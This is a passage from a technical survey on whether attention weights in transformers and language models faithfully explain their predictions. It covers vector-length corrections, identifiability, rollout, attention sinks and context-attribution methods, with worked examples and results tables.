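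People usually reduce the 2.4 million attention weights to one number per word by taking only the weights of the classification token, then using their average or maximum over the heads. BERT puts this extra token at the start of the text and passes its last hidden state to the classifier. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) give an example text for which both summaries rank "popular" as the most important word, while LIME and four gradient-based scores all rank another word first.

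### The length of the vectors

In "a dull film", a word's contribution was its attention weight times the classifier's reading of its hidden state. A head's output has the same structure, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᵒ

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, Wᵛ and bᵛ turn it into a value vector, and Wᵒ maps the result back to the dimension of a hidden state. A weight of 0.8 on a transformed vector f(xⱼ) of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 4 contributes a vector twice as long. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) rather than the weight αᵢⱼ alone.

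They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many heads give a large share of their attention to the separator token, which BERT inserts to mark where a passage ends. The separator contributed little when its contribution was measured by length. Its transformed vector tended to be short when its weight was large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06, so weight and length were almost unrelated.

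Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), while the attention weights were nearly unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT apparently reduces the influence of very common words by shortening their vectors, which a heat-map of weights can't show. In a transformer for German-to-English translation, vector lengths also gave more accurate word alignments than the weights.

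Length is still not the same as influence on the prediction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that the later layers ignore. Lopardo and colleagues worked out what is missing for a small model with one layer of self-attention and a linear classifier, θ. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of token t is exactly

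αₜ [Wᵥᵀθ + (θ · (vₜ − v̄) / √m) Wₖᵀq]

where v̄ is the head's output, q is the query of the classification token, and Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value, and the second is the effect of changing its attention weight. For long texts without repeated words, the score that LIME gives the token is approximately

1.5 × [αₜ(θ · vₜ) − α′ₜ(θ · v′ₜ)]

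The primes refer to the "unknown word" symbol that LIME substitutes for the token. Both formulas contain the attention weight, like the gradient in a non-contextual model, but they also contain θ and the values. If θ · vₜ is 0, the term with the token's attention weight drops out of LIME's score, however large the weight is.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than the weights alone. Their formulas show which factors the weights omit. But LIME gives a word that matters a score close to zero if the "unknown word" symbol that replaces it contributes as much as the word does. Their exact results also don't extend to a model with many layers, where the value vectors pass through further attention and feed-forward networks before they reach a classifier.

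### Different weights, identical output

Jain and Wallace's adversarial attention weights left the prediction almost unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights in a transformer can give exactly the same head output.

The transformed vectors f(xⱼ) form a matrix T with one row per token, and the head's output is the weights multiplied by T. In BERT, every row of T comes from a value vector with 64 components, so the rank of T, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most 64. For a text of 128 tokens, there are therefore at least 64 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes at most one of these. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change in any remaining direction keeps them positive.

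For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2, the attention weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) both give an output of 1.1. Switching from the first set of weights to the second moves the highest weight from the second token to the third, but every later calculation in the model stays the same.

Brunner and colleagues suggested separating the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call effective attention, from the part that T cancels. In the tiny case, effective attention is (0, 0.22, 0.44) for both sets of weights. It is 0 for the token whose value is 0, but it doesn't sum to 1, and in other cases it can be negative. In BERT, they found no difference between raw and effective attention for texts of up to 64 tokens. Beyond that length, their correlation fell as the text grew.

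In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested this on BERT with five language tasks. A token that gets a lot of attention from every position appears as a vertical stripe in an attention map. On one inference task, the share of maps with only vertical stripes fell from 27.9% to 11.5% when they switched from raw to effective attention. The separator and punctuation tokens lost most of their prominence, which agrees with the findings of Kobayashi and colleagues. But the two corrections disagree about the classification token, one of the most prominent tokens in BERT. It did not lose most of its prominence under effective attention, although its contribution is small when measured by vector length.

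The proof has also drawn two replies. In one, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that alternative weights count only if the head could have produced them. The scores before the softmax come from multiplying queries by keys, so the table of scores for a whole text can't have a rank above the size of the keys, again 64. They took a sample of IMDB reviews with 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review. Every set needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

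This makes the weights closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues' proof suggests, but Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee uniqueness. Their alternatives were random and changed the weights of every position at once, which makes a high rank almost certain. Changing the weights of a single position raises the rank by at most one, so less drastic alternatives may well be possible. This matters for heat-maps, which usually show the weights of a single position.

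They also proposed changes to the model. Shrinking the keys leaves fewer alternatives, and it didn't hurt performance in their one-layer classifiers. On IMDB, accuracy was 80.3% with keys of 64 components and 88.4% with keys of just one. Making the value vectors at least as long as the longest text removes the problem, provided that the rows of T are independent. In practice, the rows were independent for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Language models can now read hundreds of thousands of tokens, so value vectors of that length are impractical for them.

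Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention more directly. Their "efficient attention" also removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, but keeps the sum of the weights at 1. They report that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights and the original weights have the same efficient attention when the predictions are the same, and that exchanging one efficient attention for another changes the prediction. They therefore argue that efficient attention supports the kind of claim a faithful explanation needs, namely that the output would have been different if the attention had been different.

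The table applies both corrections to the three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2.

| Raw weights | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.10 | 0, 0.22, 0.44 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.38 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.10 | 0, 0.22, 0.44 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.38 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 1.93 | 0, 0.39, 0.77 | −0.13, 0.33, 0.80 |

Efficient attention is the same for the first two rows, as Naim and Asher say. But it has a negative value in the last row, which they say is impossible. It also gives the first token a share of 0.28 in the first two rows, even though that token has a value of 0 and so adds nothing to the output. So even if a correction assigns exactly one set of numbers to each output, those numbers can still be misleading about which tokens contributed.

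### Information that moves between layers

What hidden states represent changes from layer to layer. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden state in BERT responds to each input token, and expressed the responses as shares of the total. The median share of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. A large weight on "film" in the last layer is thus a weight on a hidden state in which "film" typically accounts for only about a tenth of the response to the input.

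A word can apparently still be identified from its hidden state even when most of that state's content comes from other words. In the last layer, the token at the same position was still the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases. Brunner and colleagues also recovered 93% of the tokens from the last hidden states by applying a learned linear transformation and picking the most similar token in the sentence.

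Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Both average the heads in each layer and allow for the residual connection by giving it half of the total:

A = ½W + ½I

W is the layer's table of average weights, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own state. **Attention rollout** treats each number in A as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the proportions along each path from an input token to the final state and adds the products, which is equivalent to multiplying the layers' matrices. **Attention flow** treats the numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from the token to the final state, given that a single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

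Take a two-layer model that reads "dull film" and classifies it from the final state at "film". In the second layer, that position gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to "dull". In the first layer, it gave 0.9 to "dull" and 0.1 to itself, while the position of "dull" gave 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to "film". With the residual connection, the proportions become:

| Position | Share from "dull" | Share from "film" |
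| --- | --- | --- |
| "dull", first layer | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "film", first layer | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| "film", second layer | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Information from the word "dull" can reach the final state by two paths. Rollout gives 0.20 × 0.95 for the path through the position of "dull" and 0.80 × 0.45 for the path through "film", which add up to 0.55. The same calculation gives the word "film" 0.45. For flow, the narrowest pipes on the two paths from "dull" have capacities of 0.20 and 0.45, a total of 0.65, and those from "film" have 0.05 and 0.55, a total of 0.60. Raw attention in the last layer favours "film" by 0.6 to 0.4, but both methods rank "dull" first, because the position of "film" had already absorbed much of it. (In deeper models several paths may share a pipe, so one can't simply add them up to get the flow.)

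Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. They also tested them on DistilBERT with film reviews. The table shows each method's mean rank correlation, at the final layer, with two other measures of importance. "Blank-out" means replacing one token at a time with an unknown-word symbol.

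| Method | Verb model, blank-out | Verb model, gradient | DistilBERT, gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the verb model, the correlation between raw attention and blank-out fell from 0.69 in the first layer, before any mixing, to −0.11 in the third. This fits the idea that mixing makes the later weights hard to read. Both methods restore much of the lost correlation, but they barely help on DistilBERT. That may be because they still ignore the length of the value vectors, treat all heads as equal and assume that the residual connection always carries half of the information.

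Most large language models are decoders, transformers that generate text and in which each position has access only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in these models. *AtMan* (2023) reported that flow was too slow for large models. It also adapted rollout to a decoder and found large artefacts in the heat-maps. Rollout remains in use, but recent work makes more modest claims for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as a description of the attention pathway, not of how the hidden states change.

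### Weights without a minus sign

Attention weights have no sign, so they can't show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction. Serrano and Smith's removal tests had already given some evidence that this is a problem, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*.

Their test removes the input feature with the largest score and checks the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the score was positive, confidence should fall. If confidence rises instead, the feature had been working against the prediction and the explanation wrongly presented it as support, which they count as a violation. In one of their examples, a Yelp review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model labels it negative. Raw attention gives positive weights to both phrases.

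Liu and colleagues removed features in three ways and averaged the results. The table shows the share of cases with a violation for raw attention and for three scores that combine raw attention with the gradient with respect to the attention weight. In VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images, the features are image regions.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
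| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

On VQA 2.0, the top feature in raw attention thus worked against the answer in two cases out of five. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the missing sign, but their figures suggest a second cause. Attention times the size of the gradient is never negative either, yet it has far fewer violations than raw attention, and on AG News it does better than attention with the correct sign added. Much of the improvement must therefore come from picking a different feature that has a strong effect.

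The test also slightly favours attention times gradient, because one of its three ways of removing a feature is to set the feature's attention weight to zero, and attention times gradient is a first-order estimate of the effect of doing so. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that its violation rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the transformers they tested than in simpler attention models, and that violations became more common for nearly every method as they added layers.

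Measuring the length of the vectors doesn't solve this problem, because lengths are never negative. In two of the models that answer questions about images, Kobayashi and colleagues' score had about the same violation rate as raw attention, roughly 40%. Rollout has the same limitation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which still uses rollout for image classifiers, notes that rollout gives the same map whichever class has the highest score. The same vector can raise the score of one class and lower that of another, so the sign of its contribution depends on the output being explained, which none of these measures takes into account.

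### Attention sinks

BERT's separator was an early case of what researchers now call an attention sink, a token that gets a large share of the attention from many positions almost regardless of its content. In large language models the sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements on a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average over all layers and 83% in one layer. A heat-map of such a model's attention may mostly highlight a token that nobody would consider a reason for the model's output.

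The leading explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even at positions where the head has nothing useful to add, so the head puts nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The head's output is then close to zero too, and the hidden state passes through the residual connection almost unchanged. Researchers suspected in 2019 that this happened with BERT's separator token, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there supported the idea. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for the first token in large language models. That token's value vectors are unusually short, and its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives it a high score at almost any position.

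Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attending to the first token is useful because it slows the mixing of information, which could otherwise make the hidden states too similar. One head they studied in the language model Gemma 7B becomes active at apostrophes and attends to the first token the rest of the time.

Ran-Milo (2026) proved a version of the explanation in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, using an artificial task that resembles what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence begins with a token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the content tokens so far. At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo proved that a one-layer softmax model can do this with a very small error only if it puts nearly all its attention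 on the first token at practically every position other than the trigger.

The idea of the proof is fairly simple. If the model instead put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where the output must be zero, those tokens' value vectors would have to be close to zero. But the model needs the same vectors to compute the average at the trigger, and vectors close to zero would have lost the content it must average. The first token has no such content, so its value vector can be zero without harm.

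With ReLU attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to 1, the task has a perfect solution that gives the first token no attention. In experiments, replacing softmax with ReLU also removed the sinks. This is good evidence that the requirement that weights sum to 1 causes sinks of this kind. The theorem is weaker for deeper models, where it guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position.

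The theorem assumes a token without content and doesn't explain why real models use the first token as a sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the structure of a decoder, where every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Attention therefore never mixes anything from other tokens into it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the mechanism to feed-forward networks in a few early layers, which give certain tokens extremely large activations. A later normalisation step turns all of these tokens into nearly the same vector, so their keys hardly vary from one text to the next, and heads whose queries align with those keys have a permanent sink.

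Softmax may not be the only cause of attention sinks. Ran-Milo remarks that models based on Mamba, which does not use softmax attention, have no sinks, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) has since reported a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, which becomes stronger in later layers.

A sink doesn't always mean that a head is inactive. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images, both of which produce the same stripe in the attention map. In one kind, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the normal length, so attending to it did almost nothing. In the other, the value vector had a normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector to many positions. Setting the sink's value vector to zero had little effect on the final states with the first kind and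 a clear effect with the second. One can tell the two kinds apart from the weights and value vectors together, but not from the weights alone.

Newer designs are meant to give heads another way to do nothing. A gate can scale a head's output down to zero, so the head doesn't need a sink for that purpose. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to their image models, the inactive sinks disappeared but the broadcasting ones became more common. Adding an extra learned score to the softmax also lets attention go to no token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the extra score absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. MiniMax left the extra score out of the final design.

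For someone who only wants to read the weights of an existing model, the obvious remedy is to ignore the first token. *Learning What Matters* (2026) shows that this can help or hurt, depending on the task. In Qwen language models that had to find an answer among several records, the first record received the most attention in all 2,000 examples. In a task where that record never held the current answer, a selector trained to imitate the model's attention did as well as one trained on causal evidence once the first record was excluded. In another task, the first record held the answer in one example out of sixteen, and excluding it lowered the causal selector's score by three percentage points.

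## Can attention show what a current language model relied on?

Someone who gives a language model ten documents and a question may want to know which documents led to the answer. This task is called context attribution. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say a passage influenced the answer if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without it. Ablation measures this by removing passages and running the model again, but a good estimate takes dozens of runs for every answer. The model computes its attention weights anyway, so getting the same information from them would take much less computation.

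### Learning which heads to use

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token every attention head has a set of weights over the prompt. The simplest attribution score averages these weights over all heads and all tokens of the answer. Versions of this score differ in how they handle passage length. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the weights within a passage, which favours long passages. *AttnTrace* (2025), a paper on tracing answers back to text that an attacker has planted, describes a baseline that divides the total by the passage's length, which can hide one decisive sentence in a long passage.

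Averaging attention weights over all heads works for some models and fails for others. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the small model Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football match and asked about a kicker's shortest field goal. It answers that he made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards, the shortest being 21. One head in layer 19 gives high weights to these three numbers in the report, while two heads in other layers attend to seemingly unrelated text. The average over all heads is highest for an arbitrary-looking token.

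Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Here Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to passage s, summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads has one coefficient, which stays the same for every prompt.

Suppose a model has two attention heads and a prompt has two passages, only the first of which contains the answer. The last row uses coefficients of 1 and 0.05.

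| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention from head 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Attention from head 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Weighted by coefficients | 0.605 | 0.14 |

The average favours the wrong passage because head 2 gives it so much attention. To find better coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ablation as the training target. They remove each token of a training prompt with a probability of one half, record the probability p that the model now gives to its original answer, and repeat this 32 times. The predicted effect of an ablation is the sum of the scores of whatever remains. Training then chooses the coefficients that

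maximise the correlation between Σ score(s) over the remaining tokens and ln(p / (1 − p))

averaged over the training prompts. The logarithm turns the probability into a number without upper or lower limits, which a sum can predict more easily. If removing passage 1 lowers p from 0.9 to 0.2, this number falls from 2.2 to −1.4. If removing passage 2 changes nothing, training will reduce the coefficient of head 2.

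The method removes a token by blocking attention to it in every layer and head, so no other position can receive information from it. Training on 2,000 prompts takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new answer then requires no ablations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries (CNN DailyMail) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), using 400 examples from each. They also tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and attributed the answer to parts of that reasoning as well as to the prompt. They measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, which were either sentences or single tokens. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities after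 they removed sources at random.

AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients. It came close to a method that performs many ablations for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Efficient software often doesn't store attention weights, but even when AT2 had to recompute them, it took less than half as long as one run of the model. The ablation method needed at least 32 runs for similar quality.

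They also used the scores to shorten prompts. HotpotQA questions need information from two passages, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. When they kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked again, the answers improved more than when they selected passages by average attention or by 32 ablations.

These results show that attention weights contain a good deal of information about influence. But the weights alone don't show which heads to trust, and AT2 had to learn this from ablations. AT2 is both trained and evaluated on the effects of removal, so its success means that it predicts those effects on new prompts.

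Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention two further limits. A sum of separate scores can't represent interactions, such as redundancy between two passages that state the same fact. The weights also reflect evidence for all the words the model might produce next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the weights don't show which evidence supports which word.

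### Combining attention with gradients

A gradient can connect attention to one particular word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method called Grad-ELLM, which scores token i in each layer by

max(0, λᵢ (g · vᵢ))

The vector g is the gradient of the chosen word's logit (its score before the final softmax) with respect to the attention layer's output, and vᵢ is the token's value vector. The product g · vᵢ has the same role as the classifier's reading in the example "a dull film". For λᵢ, Huang and Chan use query-key scores rescaled between 0 and 1, because the softmax weights are too concentrated on a few tokens. Grad-ELLM therefore explains the model's answer with different weights from those the model used. It also sets negative contributions to zero, so it can't show evidence against the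 answer.

Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in an existing test of faithfulness. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and raw attention kept 17. Random scores got 0.132 for faithfulness, better than raw attention (0.052) and all the other established methods in that comparison. Huang and Chan corrected the flaw by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

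With this correction, they compared nine methods, including random scores, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets. When the test kept the important tokens, no method had a clear lead. Last-layer attention averaged 0.493 on one model and 0.461 on the other, and Grad-ELLM averaged 0.487 and 0.454. When the test removed the important tokens, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models. It scored 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.768 and 0.507 for attention.

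The larger of these leads comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without it, attention would average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Huang and Chan also report that the methods did better than random scores only when the expected share of words was set above one half. Their results give little reason to prefer Grad-ELLM to plain attention in general.

### Passing the answer back through the layers

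Relevance propagation starts from the logit of the model's answer and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule for a linear layer. If output j is the sum of the terms zᵢwᵢⱼ, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Each input thus gets a share of the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to its contribution to zⱼ.

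An attention layer multiplies weights by values, so the method needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. One version, usually called LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values. For "a dull film", this gives each word a score equal to its weight times its reading. A newer version, AttnLRP, gives half the credit to the value and half to the weight. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the attention score, and from there to the query and the key.

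| Word | LRP | AttnLRP, through the value | AttnLRP, through the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| dull | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

"Film" adds almost nothing through its value, but its score works against the negative label because attention on "film" reduces the attention on "dull". This effect appears in the last column but not in the weights or the products.

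But the numbers in that column depend partly on convention. Adding 1 to all three scores would leave the weights and the prediction unchanged, but the entry for "dull" would change from −0.71 to −1.06. The AttnLRP shares also no longer add up to the classifier's score of −1.94, because the softmax rule loses some of the relevance.

Relevance propagation can explain a choice between two words, which helps with the problem of "cat" and "dog". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP this way to study language models' mistakes. It propagates relevance back from the difference between the logits of the wrong token and an alternative, so evidence that supports both equally should largely cancel out.

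Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, introduce a related method, LTP, and compare it with attention on Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. In the other, they kept only the top-ranked tokens. The table gives the difference between the areas under the curves from the two tests, where higher is better.

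| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD (questions on a text) | IMDB (film reviews) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Average attention does surprisingly well, beating the gradient methods on all three datasets and nearly matching LTP on SQuAD. It is slightly ahead of LTP on SQuAD when only the removal of top-ranked tokens counts. LTP has a large lead on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Rollout, which is supposed to correct attention for mixing between layers, does much worse than the uncorrected weights.

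The test favoured attention by limiting which tokens were ranked. Jantsch and colleagues left out special tokens on Known 1000, and on SQuAD they ranked only the tokens in the paragraph that supports the answer, so an attention sink at the start of the prompt couldn't lower the score. Finding the right words in a paragraph already known to be relevant is also easier than finding the right paragraph among ten.

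### Where information moved, what moved and why

Researchers who study circuits try to identify the heads and other components that together produce a particular behaviour. For them, an attention pattern answers only the question of where a head took information from. What the head moved depends on the value vectors, and why it attended there depends on the queries and keys:

qᵢ · kⱼ = (W_q hᵢ) · (W_k hⱼ)

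If researchers can write each hidden state as a sum of meaningful parts, this score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of parts. In the football example, a large term might pair "needs a distance" at the position where the model is writing with "distance of a field goal" at the position of "21". The attention weight on "21" doesn't by itself distinguish this match from other possible reasons for the weight, such as a tendency to attend to any number.

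Jantsch and colleagues varied how much emphasis LTP puts on the content that moves versus the routing, meaning the queries, keys and similar gates in the feed-forward networks. Results were best with 50% to 70% of the emphasis on content for input tokens, and with about 80% on routing for individual heads and neurons. A method that treats attention weights as constants may therefore be adequate for highlighting the important tokens in a prompt but miss much of what individual heads and neurons do.

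The standard way to check such claims is activation patching. Researchers run the model on one input, replace one component's output with the output it produced on another input, and measure how the answer changes. Jantsch and colleagues did this with all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. About 900 heads had a negligible effect. If other tasks are similar, most of the heads in an average over all heads hardly affect the answer, which would help explain why AT2 improves on that average.

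LTP identified many of the heads that did matter, sharing 14 of its top 20 with patching. The two methods' rankings of all the heads agreed much less (rank correlation 0.39), mostly because of the 900 heads with little effect. LTP can also miss heads that suppress competing words. In a removal test on the same task, simply ranking heads by the size of their activations scored slightly higher overall than LTP (92.9 against 86.9), although LTP found the most important components sooner.

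### Prompts where the source is known

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) judges explanations on prompts that make the source of the answer obvious, instead of using ablation. For example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but a passage in the prompt places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. If a second passage names Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

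They tested four methods on GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models. Two use attention. The first takes the weights of the most influential head in the last layer. The second, MechLight, borrows from circuit research and searches all layers for the head that most raises the logit of the model's answer relative to the rival answer. It then highlights the tokens that head attends to.

The table shows how highly each method ranked the answer word in the passage. The figures are averages of 1 divided by the rank, so 1 means the word always ranked first and 0.5 corresponds to second place. For one passage, the figures for MechLight and Integrated Gradients are medians over models and datasets, and the others are means.

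| Method | One conflicting passage | Two conflicting passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, last layer | 0.147 | 0.162 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| MechLight | 0.345 | 0.526 |

The choice of head matters, as it did for AT2. But even MechLight's highlights removed only about 25% of the uncertainty about which of two passages the model had used. All the methods became less accurate as passages got longer. In long prompts, the attention-based methods tended to favour the first passage, while Integrated Gradients and removing single tokens favoured the second. The bias remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, and they could not determine whether it comes from the models or from the explanation methods.

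MechLight also requires both candidate answers in advance. It searches for a head that favours the passage's answer when the model used the passage, and for one that favours the remembered answer when it did not. Its highlights may therefore differ between the two cases partly because the search criteria differ. A summary or a long report usually has no single rival answer to compare with.

Sun and colleagues used passages that contradict what the model knows because, if the two agreed, the answer could have come from either. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examine the case where the two agree in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. Removing a passage that states something the model learned in training may not change the answer, so the passage can get a score near zero even though it supports the answer. They compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before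 and after a model was fine-tuned on the relevant material. On Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

None of these methods uses attention weights, but AT2, which learns to predict the effects of removals, would probably have the same problem. A score near zero is correct if the user wants to know whether the answer would have changed without the passage, but misleading if they want a passage to check the answer against.

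Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem during training. Its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so it is already trained on inputs where a mask marks a position that holds no information. This makes removal a fairer test for Steerling-8B, but not for models trained in the usual way. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

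### Does the answer depend on the model?

The encoder made a large difference for BiLSTMs and simpler classifiers. The closest equivalent for language models is Arras and colleagues' comparison of pretrained families. They used 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose the singular or plural form of a verb, and checked how highly each method ranked the verb's subject. The figures are again averages of 1 divided by the rank. ALTI-Logit, another method, traces contributions through the attention layers with the weights held constant, but doesn't trace them through the feed-forward networks.

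| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT2-small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

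ALTI-Logit works best for GPT-2 and AttnLRP for Llama, at both sizes tested in each family. Both families are decoders, so reading direction can't explain the reversal, and Arras and colleagues don't know the cause. Their test assumes that a model gets the verb right by using its subject, but a word such as "these" can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural. The results could differ between families partly because the models use different clues.

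Other studies suggest that the usefulness of raw attention, which is not part of this comparison, also varies from model to model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini, where the heads with large AT2 coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers rather than spread more evenly, as they are in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. Jantsch and colleagues, however, report that the methods ranked in the same order on five other models as on Llama-3.1-8B.

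None of these studies varies how much context a model mixes while keeping everything else the same. The models also differ in training data, size and tokenisation. The results give good reason to test an attribution method on the model one wants to explain, but they can't show whether contextualisation weakens attention as an explanation in language models, as it appears to in BiLSTMs. Most of the models have between one and eight billion parameters, and all have public weights, because these methods need access to a model's internal calculations. Users of a commercial model that keeps those calculations private can't apply them.

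## Does attention explain in another sense, or for another purpose?

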